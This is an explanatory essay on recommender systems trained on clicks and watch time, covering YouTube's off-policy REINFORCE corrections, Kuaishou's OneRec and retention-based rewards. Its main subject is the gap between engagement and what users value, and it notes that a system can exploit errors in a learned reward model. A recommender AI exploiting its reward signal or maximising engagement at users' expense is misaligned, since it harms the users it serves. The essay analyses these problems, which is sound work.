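# Recommender systems trained on logged engagement, and the gap between engagement and what users value

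## How a recommender learns from records of clicks and viewing

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person from a collection too large to browse. Video sites, music services, online shops and social networks all use them. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write that recommended content now makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on such platforms. Companies train these systems mainly on records of what people clicked, how long they watched and whether they came back. Some companies use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns to choose actions that maximise a total numerical reward over time. With or without reinforcement learning, the recommender can keep people watching longer while leaving them no better off, or worse off.

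### One visit to a video site

Suppose a woman opens a video site to find out how to fix a bicycle brake. The site has millions of videos and very little time to choose which ones to show her. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, the recommender handles more than 400,000 requests a second and has under half a second for each, according to the OneRec Team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). No site can run its best model over every video at that speed, so most split the job into stages.

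Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described YouTube's version, in which one model generates candidates and another ranks them. A blog summary of their paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), reports that the first model selects some hundreds of candidates from millions of videos. The proportions were similar ten years later in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), a study of recommenders built on language models, where several hundred items go to the ranker and about ten reach the user when the model does the whole job.

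Candidate generators are fast because they do most of their computation in advance. In the common "two-tower" design, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another turns each video into a list of the same length. The site computes the videos' lists beforehand, so to find candidates it only has to search for the videos whose numbers best match the user's. There is another reason, besides speed, to keep this stage separate. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that rankers learn only from items that were already fairly relevant, which makes them unreliable on the rest of the catalogue.

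The ranker then puts the candidates in order. Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026), in *LIGE-GR*, describe how Meta does this on Instagram Reels and Facebook Video. For each candidate a model predicts the probability that the user will like it, share it, follow its maker, or watch for more than ten seconds. A formula fixed beforehand combines the predictions into one score:

score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(follow) + w₃·P(share) + …

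Choosing the weights w is as much a business decision as a technical one, because they determine how many likes count as much as one share. Further rules lower the score of a video that resembles the one just above it and block combinations the company forbids. The user then sees the top ten or so videos.

A visitor clicks a four-minute repair video, watches it to the end and ignores the one beside it, and the site stores all of this. Researchers call such records implicit feedback because the site has to infer the user's preferences from what she did. A star rating is explicit feedback, which she gives on purpose. Researchers don't always classify the same action the same way. De Pasquale and colleagues count a purchase as implicit, while Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, count it as explicit. Platforms rely on implicit feedback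 because they have so much of it, whereas most users rate no more than a tiny fraction of what they see.

### Predicting a click and choosing for later reward

The standard notation for reinforcement learning fits this visit without much forcing. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, set it out for a candidate generator at YouTube, the best documented system of its kind. The state s is a summary of the user at one moment, built mostly from her history. The action a is the item the system recommends. The policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each item a probability of being the recommendation in a given state; π(a|s) denotes that probability. The reward r(s, a) is a number that the company computes from what the user does next, such as the minutes she watches. Her response changes the state, the policy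 acts again, and so on until she leaves. Training looks for the policy with the largest value of

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over users and visits when π makes all the choices. The sum inside the brackets is the return. In practice engineers usually shrink later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The closer γ comes to 1, the longer the horizon, meaning the stretch of future that influences the choice.

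For most recommenders, engineers fit a model to predict the user's response to each item, and the site shows the items with the highest predictions. This is supervised learning, in which the logged response is treated as the right answer and training reduces the model's error. The prediction doesn't cover what the user does after that response, unless engineers include it in the quantity the model predicts.

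In Matveev and colleagues' work on music recommendation, the reward is 1 if the listener likes a track, plus a tenth of the share of the track she plays, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. For a hypothetical listener, track A would earn a like and a full play, after which she would close the app. Track B would earn a full play and no like, but it would lead her to two more tracks that she likes and plays through. Track A has an immediate reward of 1.1 and track B only 0.1, so a system that ranks by immediate reward plays A. The return from A is still 1.1, while the return from B is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.1, or about 1.98, so a policy trained on the return plays B. The calculation does not show whether the listener would have preferred the longer session.

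### Why training relies on old records

Programs that learn games by reinforcement learning can play against themselves millions of times, but a recommender cannot practice this way. When Chen and colleagues wrote, nobody could simulate users realistically enough to train on, and the only way to learn how a person would respond to a video was to show it to a person. Every experiment therefore takes up somebody's attention, and a bad guess gives a real user a bad recommendation. Learning was also harder because YouTube's system collected data in batches several hours apart, and much of that data came from other recommenders on the site that the team did not control.

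The new policy has to learn from choices made by an older policy, or a mixture of older policies, called the logging policy. This is known as off-policy learning. The log contains responses only to items that the logging policy showed someone. If a visitor never clicked on a video about brake cables, she may have had no interest in it or may never have seen it. De Pasquale and colleagues list this ambiguity under exposure bias. The OneRec Team describe the practical effect at Kuaishou, where a model that only imitates the log cannot outperform the system that produced it. Chen and colleagues addressed the problem of learning from another policy's choices by reweighting them.

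### Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing

After the repair video, the site offers the visitor with the broken brake a compilation of cycling crashes, then another, and she stays for ninety minutes. Her clicks and viewing time are engagement, which is recorded behaviour. The next morning the site asks her to rate one of the compilations, and she gives it two stars out of five. Her rating measures satisfaction, which is what a user says about an item or a session when asked. Over the following two months she goes to bed late on most weeknights and is tired at work. This concerns her wellbeing, or how her life goes over weeks or months, which neither the click log nor a survey about a single video measures directly.

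The technical papers often use these words differently. Chen and colleagues aim to maximise each user's "long term satisfaction", but they measure it by clicks and watch time. Matveev and colleagues also aim at satisfaction, and their reward consists of likes and listening. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix recommender whose training gives more weight to viewing that tends to precede a member's return or wider exploration of the catalogue. Returning the next week is probably better evidence of satisfaction than a click, but it is still behaviour, and people also return to things they wish they used less. By the definitions above, all three systems are trained to increase engagement, over shorter or longer periods.

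### The value gap

Let J_E(π) be the earlier objective with engagement as the reward, so it is the expected total of clicks, minutes or whatever else the company counts. Let J_U(π) be the expected value of the same visits to the user, measured by her own considered judgement or by her wellbeing. J_U need not be a sum over videos, because some effects, such as lost sleep, result from the whole evening's viewing and cannot sensibly be divided among individual videos.

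The value gap of a policy is the difference between the two,

G(π) = J_E(π) − J_U(π),

once both are on a common scale. Finding that scale is awkward, because no agreed exchange rate exists between minutes of viewing and a person's good. A comparison between an old policy π₀ and a new one π₁ avoids the difficulty, since it needs only the direction of each change. The harmful case is

J_E(π₁) > J_E(π₀) and J_U(π₁) < J_U(π₀).

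In this case, the new policy looks like an improvement on the company's dashboard but makes users worse off. In a milder case, engagement rises and J_U stays the same, so users spend more time without gaining any value. Engagement and J_U can also rise together, as when a better policy finds the brake video faster and the visitor then enjoys an hour of touring films, so neither case implies that engagement is bad in itself. Both quantities are averages, so J_U can rise even if some group of users is worse off.

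This is a question of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because the system can cause harm without malfunctioning. The policy π₁ does exactly what its engineers trained it to do. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) calls this "functional misalignment" and attributes it to signals that diverge from what people value even when the system works as designed. Lerman also attributes political polarisation and part of the decline in adolescent mental health to the same mechanism. That is a much larger claim, and Lerman acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains in dispute, but the definition of the gap does not depend on that claim.

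The other reason is that the log does not record what the evening was worth to the person. Each row contains the state, the item and the response. Ten times as many rows would give a better estimate of J_E, but estimating J_U would require a further measurement, such as a survey, or an assumption about how behaviour relates to value. Either way, the company would be using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one it cannot measure directly.

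### Which systems use reinforcement learning

Supervised prediction of engagement is still the usual method. Srinivas and colleagues call separate predictions combined into a weighted score the general framework of today's leading products. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the feed ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement, and a copy of the code's documentation, *x algorithm*, confirms that the final score is a weighted combination of them. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that generates candidates for YouTube's long and short videos, the same stage at which the 2019 policy worked. They trained it by supervised learning on videos that users had clicked, giving more weight to clicks with a higher handcrafted reward. Netflix's GenRec is trained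 in a similar way. Li and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that reinforcement learning gave further gains, but they put it off because of the cost of training.

OneRec, Kuaishou's video recommender, was handling about a quarter of the requests on the company's main apps when its 2025 report appeared. During training, the model generates 512 videos for each of a small sample of users. A second network, trained on records of views, likes and similar responses, scores the videos, and the model is then updated to make high-scoring ones more likely. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) notes that a recommender can exploit errors in such a scoring network, and describes a switch to rewards based on real users' responses once OneRec was fully deployed. In live tests on the main Kuaishou app, likes rose by 6.6% when the rewards came from the scoring network and by 2.4% when they came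 from users' responses. The choice of reward evidently makes a considerable difference, even between rewards that both measure engagement.

De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommendation as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. That may be fair as a count of companies, but it understates Kuaishou's use of the technique. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a more useful general description of production systems, in which reinforcement learning controls one narrow component within an established system. Meta's new method fits that pattern. Srinivas and colleagues kept the existing predictions and added a search for the list of about ten videos that is best as a whole, which they interpret as reinforcement learning. Time spent on Instagram Reels rose by 1.14%.

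Systems described as reinforcement learning also differ in how far ahead they optimise. Matveev and colleagues object that OneRec's original training aligns the policy with a scoring model rather than optimising long-term reward. Much of the newer research takes a similar approach. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, for example, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train next-item recommenders with rewards from a fixed "teacher" model. Such a system may take little more account of long-term effects than a click predictor does.

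A ranker that always shows the item with the highest predicted engagement is also a policy, one that gives that item a probability of 1, so J_E and J_U are defined for it too. Evidence that people regret what an engagement-ranked feed shows them is therefore also evidence about the direction of the gap under reinforcement learning with the same reward. The size of the gap may differ, because a method that raises engagement more effectively can also move further from what users value. Findings about long horizons transfer less well. A policy trained on the return gets credit for any recommendation that makes the user engage more later, while a model trained only to predict the next click does not, even if its recommendations happen to change people too. Finding no problem with a click predictor is therefore only weak evidence that a system with a horizon of weeks has none.

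## Learning from logs that an earlier system produced

The recommender that Chen and colleagues described in 2019 is now a historical system, but it is still the best one to study because they published the method, including its approximations, and tested the main parts separately on YouTube's users. They started from REINFORCE, an algorithm that improves a policy by trying actions and making the well-rewarded ones more likely. REINFORCE assumes that the actions came from the policy being trained, but most of the actions in YouTube's log came from other policies. Much of the method corrects for that mismatch.

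### The policy gradient

A neural network's output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them in small steps, each in the direction that raises the objective J(π) fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇J. For a single recommendation, J is the sum of π(a)r(a) over all items a, so

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a).

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. It looks cosmetic, but it turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own recommendations, and engineers can estimate an average from a sample. They let the policy recommend items, record the rewards, and average r(a)∇log π(a) over the results. For a series of recommendations, the return from each point onward takes the place of the single reward:

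∇J(π) = E[ Σ Rₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ], where Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Each recorded recommendation therefore raises the probability of recommending that item to users in that state, in proportion to the reward that followed. At YouTube, this reward, Rₜ, covered the next 4 to 10 hours. If the woman with the broken brake watched a repair video at noon and touring films at three, the films added to the reward for recommending the repair video.

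Chen and colleagues say that the immediate reward reflects several kinds of user activity, but they do not give its formula. Recommended videos that the user didn't click earned a reward of zero, and the team left them out of the policy's updates. Ignoring a video therefore did not directly lower the probability that the policy would recommend it. That probability fell only when the probabilities of other videos rose, because they all have to add up to 1.

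As in a two-tower model, the policy compares a list of numbers for the user, s, with a list for each video, vₐ. A recurrent neural network, which processes a history one event at a time, computes s. The probability of recommending video a is

π(a|s) = exp(s·vₐ/T) / Σ_b exp(s·v_b/T).

This formula, a softmax, gives every video some probability and gives more to the videos whose numbers match the user's. The temperature T, normally 1, controls how evenly the probability spreads. The denominator sums over millions of videos, too many to compute for each example, so the team sampled videos during training and used a fast approximate search for the best matches when serving users.

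### Reweighting an older policy's choices

The gradient above is an average over what the new policy π would recommend. The log is a sample of what the logging policy recommended, and from here on β denotes that policy. Importance weighting converts one average into the other. For any quantity f(a),

Σ π(a) f(a) = Σ β(a) × [π(a)/β(a)] × f(a),

so an average over the log gives the right answer if each row counts π(a)/β(a) times. Suppose the logging policy recommended the brake video on 1% of visits like hers, and the new policy would recommend it on 4%. Each logged recommendation of that video then counts four times. A crash compilation that the logging policy showed on 10% of visits and the new policy would show on 5% counts half.

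Chen and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a toy problem with ten items and no user history. Item i earns a reward of i, so item 10 is the best. The logging policy favours low-reward items, picking item i with probability (11 − i)/55, which is 18.2% for item 1 and 1.8% for item 10.

A learner that ignores where the data came from maximises Σ β(a) r(a) log π(a). The maximum is where π(a) is proportional to β(a)r(a), which here is i(11 − i) up to a constant. The ten values of i(11 − i) add up to 220, so items 5 and 6 get 30/220 each, or 13.6%, and item 10 gets 10/220, or 4.5%, the same as item 1. This policy's average reward is 5.5, which is higher than the logging policy's 4 but the same as picking items at random.

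With the weights, β cancels out, and the learner follows the gradient of the true average reward. If it starts by giving every item 10%, a logged appearance of item 10 has a weight of 0.1 ÷ (1/55) = 5.5, and an appearance of item 1 has a weight of 0.55. Training then converges on item 10, for an average reward of 10. The result would be the same with any logging policy that showed every item at least occasionally. This condition matters because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, no reweighting can recover the response to an item that nobody ever saw, and a catalogue of millions of videos has many such items for any given user.

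### Why the full weight is too noisy

On a real site, unlike in the toy problem, the return Rₜ also depends on everything the system recommended afterwards. The exact weight is therefore the product of π/β for the current recommendation, π/β for every later one, and the ratio of how often the two policies would bring a user to the current state.

Multiplying many ratios causes trouble even when each one is modest. Suppose a visit contains 20 recommendations in a row. At each step, there is a one-third chance that the new policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to make the recorded choice, and a two-thirds chance that it is half as likely. The average ratio is 1, as it should be, and so is the average product over 20 steps. But the typical product is 1/64, and about four sequences in a thousand account for two-thirds of the total weight. Out of a million logged visits, fewer than 4,000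 would determine most of what the policy learned, so training on a different million could produce a quite different policy. Statisticians call this instability high variance.

Chen and colleagues dealt with it by dropping nearly all the factors. They kept only the ratio for the current recommendation:

∇J ≈ average over the log of [π(aₜ|sₜ)/β(aₜ|sₜ)] × Rₜ × ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ).

They call this a first-order approximation. In effect, training estimates the result of letting the new policy make one recommendation while the old policies make all the others. If the repair video had a high return because an older system followed it with excellent touring films, training still gives the video that credit, even if the new policy would follow it with something dull.

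The resulting estimate is biased, though much less noisy. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the approximation's effect on total reward has a limit, which grows with the distance between the new policy π and the old policy β. But they also argue that a recommender needs substantial policy changes because catalogues and users' behaviour change so fast, and they reject methods that permit only small updates for that reason. The approximation is therefore least trustworthy for the large policy changes they wanted to make.

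### Estimating the logging policy and capping the weights

The team needed β to compute π/β, but the log did not contain it. The team did not control some of the recommenders, so it could not make them record their probabilities. Some recommenders were also deterministic and always showed their top choices, so their recorded probabilities would have been 0 or 1 and of little use.

They estimated β instead, by adding a second softmax to the same network. The first softmax, or "head", produces π. The second predicts which video the mixture of old recommenders would have chosen for this user. Both heads use the same user summary s, but the team blocked the second head's gradient from flowing back into the network that computes s, so errors in predicting β couldn't alter it. They also tried two separate networks, which used more computation and brought no measurable benefit.

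The head for π trained only on videos with some reward, while the head for β trained on every recommended video, because leaving out the ignored ones would have distorted the estimate of what the old systems showed. The β head could also handle logs from a mix of deterministic recommenders. If one always shows video A to a certain kind of user and another always shows video B, their combined logs look like a random choice between A and B, and the head can learn how often each appears.

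Other companies have avoided the problem by storing the probability of each choice when the system makes it, which is only possible if one team controls the logging. Facebook's Horizon platform stored these probabilities for choices such as whether to send a notification, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

A weight can still become very large, either because the new policy strongly favours something the old ones rarely showed or because the estimate of β is too low. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the weights, replacing π/β with min(π/β, c). They used c = e³, or about 20, so a video that the new policy is 100 times as likely to recommend as the old ones were gets a weight of about 20. A lower cap makes training steadier but adds bias. The team also tried rescaling the weights within each batch and penalising the new policy for departing from the old one,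 but neither improved the live results further.

### Choosing a page of videos instead of one

The method so far learns to pick the single best video, and it will put nearly all its probability on that video if it can. But YouTube shows a page of videos, so the method needs to find several good candidates, and being certain of the first one doesn't help.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed what training maximises. Suppose the system draws K videos independently from π and removes duplicates. The chance that a particular video is missing from all K draws is (1 − π)^K, so the chance that it appears on the page is

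α = 1 − (1 − π)^K.

Putting α in place of π in the corrected gradient gives (α/β) R ∇log α, which equals (1/β) R ∇α. By the chain rule, ∇α = K(1 − π)^(K−1) ∇π, and ∇π = π ∇log π as before. The update becomes

(π/β) × K(1 − π)^(K−1) × R ∇log π.

This is the earlier update with one additional multiplier, λ = K(1 − π)^(K−1), which equals 1 when K = 1.

The production system used K = 16. A video with π = 0.01 has only a 15% chance of reaching the page. Its multiplier is 16 × 0.99¹⁵, so training pushes its probability up about 13.8 times as strongly as the ordinary correction would. A video with π = 0.2 already has a 97% chance of appearing, and its multiplier is 16 × 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.56. The multiplier equals 1 when π is about 0.17 and keeps falling as π rises further, which leaves probability for other candidates.

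In a second toy problem, the system may show two of ten items. One item has a reward of 10, another has 9, and the other eight have 1 each. The logging policy picks items uniformly at random. The ordinary correction puts almost all the probability on the best item, so the probabilities barely reflect how much better the second item is than the rest. With the top-K correction, the exact optimum is 53% on the best item and 47% on the second.

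The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that the return from a video doesn't depend on its neighbours. Neither assumption is quite true. Under the second, the formula adds no value for variety itself, so two near-identical brake tutorials are worth as much together as a tutorial and a touring film. The separate ranking stage can correct some of this afterwards.

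### Exploration

Importance weights help only with videos that somebody saw, so Chen and colleagues also wanted YouTube's system to try unfamiliar ones. They ruled out the simplest method, showing a random video now and then, because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations and a bad experience.

They sampled from the policy's own probabilities instead. The system retrieves far more of the highest-scoring videos than fit on the page, recomputes the softmax over them and samples from the result. In practice, it always included a few top videos and sampled the rest. A user might then see the policy's fortieth choice, which is probably still related to bicycles, but never a video ranked near the bottom of the catalogue. This limits the harm to users, but it also limits what the system can discover, because videos that the current policy rates very low for a user remain untested.

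### The live tests

Chen and colleagues ran A/B tests of these changes on YouTube's home page and the panel beside each video. Each test ran for several days, with models that kept training on data less than 24 hours old. The policy was one of many candidate generators, and the same separate ranker ordered their combined candidates.

The exploration test needed an unusual design because exploration can make recommendations worse immediately, while its benefit comes later, when a model trains on the resulting data. A first test used one trained model to compare sampled recommendations with the policy's top choices, and found no significant change in watch time. The team then divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two groups saw only top choices, and the third saw sampled ones. The team trained one model on data from the first and second groups, and another on data from the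 first and third. Both models had the same amount of data, but only the second learned from exploration.

The test of the off-policy correction had a more conventional design. Both models trained on data from all traffic. The control model weighted examples by reward alone, while the test model also weighted them by π/β. The test group was small, so almost all the data still came from the control model's recommendations. The top-K test compared a model using the top-K correction with one using the ordinary correction, and later tests varied K and the ceiling on the weights.

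| Change tested | Compared with | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on exploration data | Same amount of data, no exploration | +0.07% | – |
| Off-policy correction | Weighting by reward alone | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Off-policy correction alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | – |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% | – |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% | – |
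| Ceiling on weights raised from e³ to e⁵ | Ceiling of e³ | −0.52% | – |

These effects are small, but even a small percentage of YouTube's total viewing is a large amount of time. The effects can't be added together, because the team tested each change against a system that already included the earlier successful ones.

In the last row, raising the ceiling from about 20 to about 148 made the recommendations worse, although it makes the weights more nearly correct in theory. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted to a few logged choices that had earned a high reward by chance. The lower ceiling gave a more biased estimate but worked better because the data were too noisy for the less biased one.

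The tests provide less evidence about long-term planning than the language of reinforcement learning might suggest. The horizon was only 4 to 10 hours, so "long term" here means the rest of the day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the team never varied the discount factor and that both toy problems leave out the user's changing state. The results therefore don't show whether counting the next several hours of reward helped at all. The measured gains may come entirely from showing less-exposed videos and choosing better pages.

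### Did users enjoy themselves more?

With the off-policy correction, the share of YouTube's nominations from outside the control model's top-ranked videos nearly tripled. This is good evidence against a "rich get richer" cycle, in which the system promotes a video because it promoted that video before. Watch time did not change significantly, and users viewed 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this to suggest that "users are indeed getting more enjoyment".

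That reading assumes that, when total viewing time stays about the same, an additional video viewed benefits the user on average. More views in the same total time means that people spent about half a percent less time on each video. This could be because the new policy found more of what they came for in shorter videos, which would leave them better off. It could also be because they opened more unfamiliar recommendations and gave up on them sooner. Completion rates or a short survey would help to separate these explanations, but the paper includes neither.

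In the next test, the top-K correction raised watch time by 0.85% but reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. If watching more videos means more enjoyment, as assumed earlier, then enjoyment fell slightly. Chen and colleagues instead interpret the rise in watch time as a better experience. Each interpretation is reasonable alone, but using both requires a reason to prefer one measure in the first test and the other in the second. I suspect most users noticed no difference in either test.

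### What the correction leaves alone

Importance weights correct a bias in estimating which items earn reward, but they do not affect whether the reward tracks value. They improve the estimate of how a change in the policy affects J_E, the expected engagement, and the calculation does not include J_U, the value to the user. Even with unlimited data, exact knowledge of β and no cap on the weights, training would still optimize J_E.

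Suppose first that each item in the ten-item problem is worth to the user exactly the reward it earns. The logging policy then delivers an average value of 4, the uncorrected learner 5.5 and the corrected learner 10, so everyone gains from correcting the bias.

In a second version of the example, item 10 is a video that people reliably click but get nothing from, so its value is 0. For items 1 to 9, value still equals reward. The log and the training are unchanged. Average value is 3.8 under the logging policy, 5.0 under the uncorrected policy and 0 under the corrected policy. The uncorrected policy does fairly well because it spreads its recommendations across the items, and reward matches value for nine of the ten. The corrected policy is better at maximising reward, so it recommends only item 10, the one item for which reward and value differ.

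This example is deliberately extreme, since a real catalogue has no single item that wins for everyone and a real policy never converges so completely. It shows why a successful correction is no evidence about the value gap in either direction, but it doesn't show that the correction harmed anyone at YouTube. The live tests can't settle the question of the value gap either, because the control and test models in each test trained on the same reward function. The tests therefore compared ways of pursuing that reward, and the team judged them mainly by watch time.

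### Later methods for training from logs

One-step weights ignore later choices and are still noisy. Chen and colleagues accepted both weaknesses, and most research since 2019 has addressed them.

An actor-critic method addresses the first weakness by adding a second model, the critic, to the policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates the return to expect from a state or a recommendation, and the actor uses this estimate instead of the return in the log. As Lin and colleagues explain, the critic learns by temporal differences, which means that engineers train its estimate for one moment to match the immediate reward plus its own estimate for the next moment. In an off-policy version, the critic can estimate what would follow if the new policy made the later recommendations too. A dull follow-up to the repair video would then correctly reduce the repair video's credit.

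Minmin Chen and Ed Chi, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, took this route with four others in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2022). This was a change from 2019, when the team chose REINFORCE partly because methods that learn value estimates tend to be unstable with neural networks. Lin and colleagues raise a similar concern about actor-critic methods, in which each model trains on the other's output and errors can circulate between them. *Supervised Learning-enhanced Multi-Group Actor Critic for Live Stream Allocation in Feed* (2024) addresses this by adding supervised learning of the reward, which ties the critic more closely to recorded responses.

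*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an actor-critic recommender that Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, used for new products. In a one-week live test in early 2021, it increased page views of new items by 8.67% and the value of their sales by 18.03% compared with an ordinary click predictor. The state in that system is a product's history, and the return is the product's later commercial success. The objective doesn't include anything about a customer's future, not even their later engagement.

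Matveev and colleagues attack the same weakness with more weights. Their 2026 method processes a whole listening session at once, which lets them multiply the ratios for several recommendations in a row where the YouTube method kept one. They tested it on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service, holding out the last week for evaluation. The figures are estimates of the average return per session, which they calculated from the held-out log together with a learned model of listeners' responses:

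| Training method | Estimated return per session |
|---|---|
| Supervised, predicting the next track | 0.605 |
| Supervised, liked or fully played tracks only | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 0.613 |
| REINFORCE, 1 weight factor | 0.625 |
| REINFORCE, 5 factors | 0.629 |
| REINFORCE, 10 factors | 0.631 |
| REINFORCE, 15 factors | 0.630 |

Without the correction, reinforcement learning does worse than the better of the two supervised methods, so the case for using it here depends on the correction. The first factor accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement from 0.613 to 0.631, and the other nine account for the rest. The differences among 5, 10 and 15 factors are tiny, and I wouldn't give them much weight without error bars. Matveev and colleagues ran no live test, which they list as the study's main limitation.

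They also capped their weights at 0.5, far below YouTube's 20. The target policy starts as a copy of the estimated logging policy, so every weight begins at 1 and the cap immediately cuts it to 0.5. All sessions count equally until the new policy moves away from some of the recorded choices, whose weights can then fall below the cap. With a cap this low, the correction can reduce the influence of choices the new policy has abandoned, but not increase the influence of those it has come to favour. Looser caps made the new policy worse at retrieving the tracks in the held-out log. YouTube found the same trade-off on a different service, with a different model, when it raised its cap to e⁵.

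Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward can also reduce the noise. This doesn't change the average gradient when the importance weights are exact, because shifting all rewards equally favours no item over another. But a well-chosen baseline makes the individual terms smaller and so less variable. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the baseline that minimises the gradient's variance. Training with it converged substantially faster in simulated recommendation problems with large catalogues.

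*Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes improving on the logging policy without importance weights. The ten-item problem suggests why modest steps of this kind can be enough. The uncorrected learner raised the average reward from 4 to 5.5. If the company deploys that policy, collects a new log from it and trains again, each item's probability becomes proportional to i²(11 − i), then to i³(11 − i), and so on. After ten rounds, item 10 has 46% of the probability. Frequent retraining on a policy's own data thus gradually makes the correction that importance weights try to make in one step. Something similar happened with Horizon's notification policy, which began level with the old system in live comparisons and improved as more of its training data came from its own decisions. YouTube's candidate generator could rely less on this effect, because so much of its data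 came from other recommenders.

All of these methods estimate or optimize the same kind of objective more accurately. A critic, ten weight factors or an optimal baseline would each help the system find a user's highest-reward item sooner, even if that item is worthless to her.

### What YouTube has disclosed since

YouTube has changed a good deal since 2019, and at least one newer candidate generator, the language model PLUM, learns by supervised training. YouTube's public explanations for viewers and creators cover the system's goals and signals, but outsiders can't tell from them whether any part of the 2019 policy is still in use.

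YouTube's stated goals for its recommendation system have moved away from watch time to helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. YouTube says the signals it uses include likes, dislikes, requests not to see a video or channel again, and surveys that ask people to rate what they watched. It also employs outside evaluators to judge how an average viewer might perceive a video. In an interview reported in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, discussed viewer satisfaction, the time of day, the viewer's device and the growing use of large language models.

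Surveys and dislikes supply information that no algorithm could have learned from the clicks and watch times of 2019. How much they help depends on their weight in the reward, and YouTube has not published that weight. In September 2026 the company added a more direct way for viewers to say what they want. According to *Google vient de régler l'un des plus gros problèmes de YouTube* (Rakt, 2026), viewers will be able to have an AI system build a feed around a mood, an interest or a routine.

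## Rewarding later behaviour, and the incentive to change the user

YouTube's 2019 policy counted reward over the next 4 to 10 hours. Other systems count it over days or weeks, mostly for commercial reasons. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the number of people who open a short-video app each day as the app's core value. A ranker trained on clicks and watch time affects that number only indirectly. Platforms also worry that optimizing for the next click backfires. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier arguments that short-term signals can make a feed more uniform and discourage people from coming back.

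A return visit is much harder to learn from than a click, because it may come a day later, after the user has seen dozens of videos, and may depend as much on a public holiday as on any one of those videos. The systems below differ mainly in how they deal with these problems.

### From the next click to the next visit

In 2019 a Google team tested a longer-horizon ranker, SlateQ, on YouTube's home page. A slate is a set of items that the user sees together. As Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, the number of possible slates is the main obstacle. Even 20 kinds of item make 1,140 different slates of three, so SlateQ learns a value for each item and combines them:

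Q(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A) × Q̄(s, i).

Here A is the slate, P(i|s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from it, and Q̄(s, i) is the total engagement expected from then on if she does. Suppose a page offers a repair video with a 30% chance of a click and 10 minutes of expected viewing afterwards, and a touring film with a 10% chance and 40 minutes. The page's expected engagement is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 7 minutes. The formula is exact if the user picks at most one item at a time and the items she doesn't pick have no effect on her.

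Ie and colleagues trained Q̄ with temporal-difference learning on pairs of consecutive home-page visits. Because visits can be minutes or days apart, they discounted reward by elapsed time. Reward at time t₂ counts γ^((t₂−t₁)/c) times as much as reward at t₁, where c sets the time scale. The live test lasted three weeks and used the same network and inputs as the production ranker, so it is a better test of the horizon's effect than anything in the REINFORCE paper.

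Cai and colleagues at Kuaishou based the reward on how soon users return. Their system measures the time between a user's last request in one session and their first request in the next, and is trained to minimize the sum of these gaps. The policy influences which videos are shown by setting eight weights, each between 0 and 4, in a ranking formula that combines predictions of watch time, likes, follows, comments and similar responses. The user gets the six videos with the highest scores. The policy might give more weight to a likely comment for one person and to a long view for another.

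Because return times are so noisy, the team divided each one by a prediction of it. They trained separate policies for heavy and light users so that heavy users' habits would not dominate. A second critic, which covered immediate watch time and interactions plus a bonus for unfamiliar situations, had the same weight as the return-time critic. The discount factor γ is 0.95 per session, so the twentieth session ahead, about a week away for someone who opens the app three times a day, counts for 36% as much as the current one. In a simulator built from public short-video data, a basic version of the method reduced the average return time to 1.96 days with γ = 0.9, compared with 2.00 days with γ = 0.

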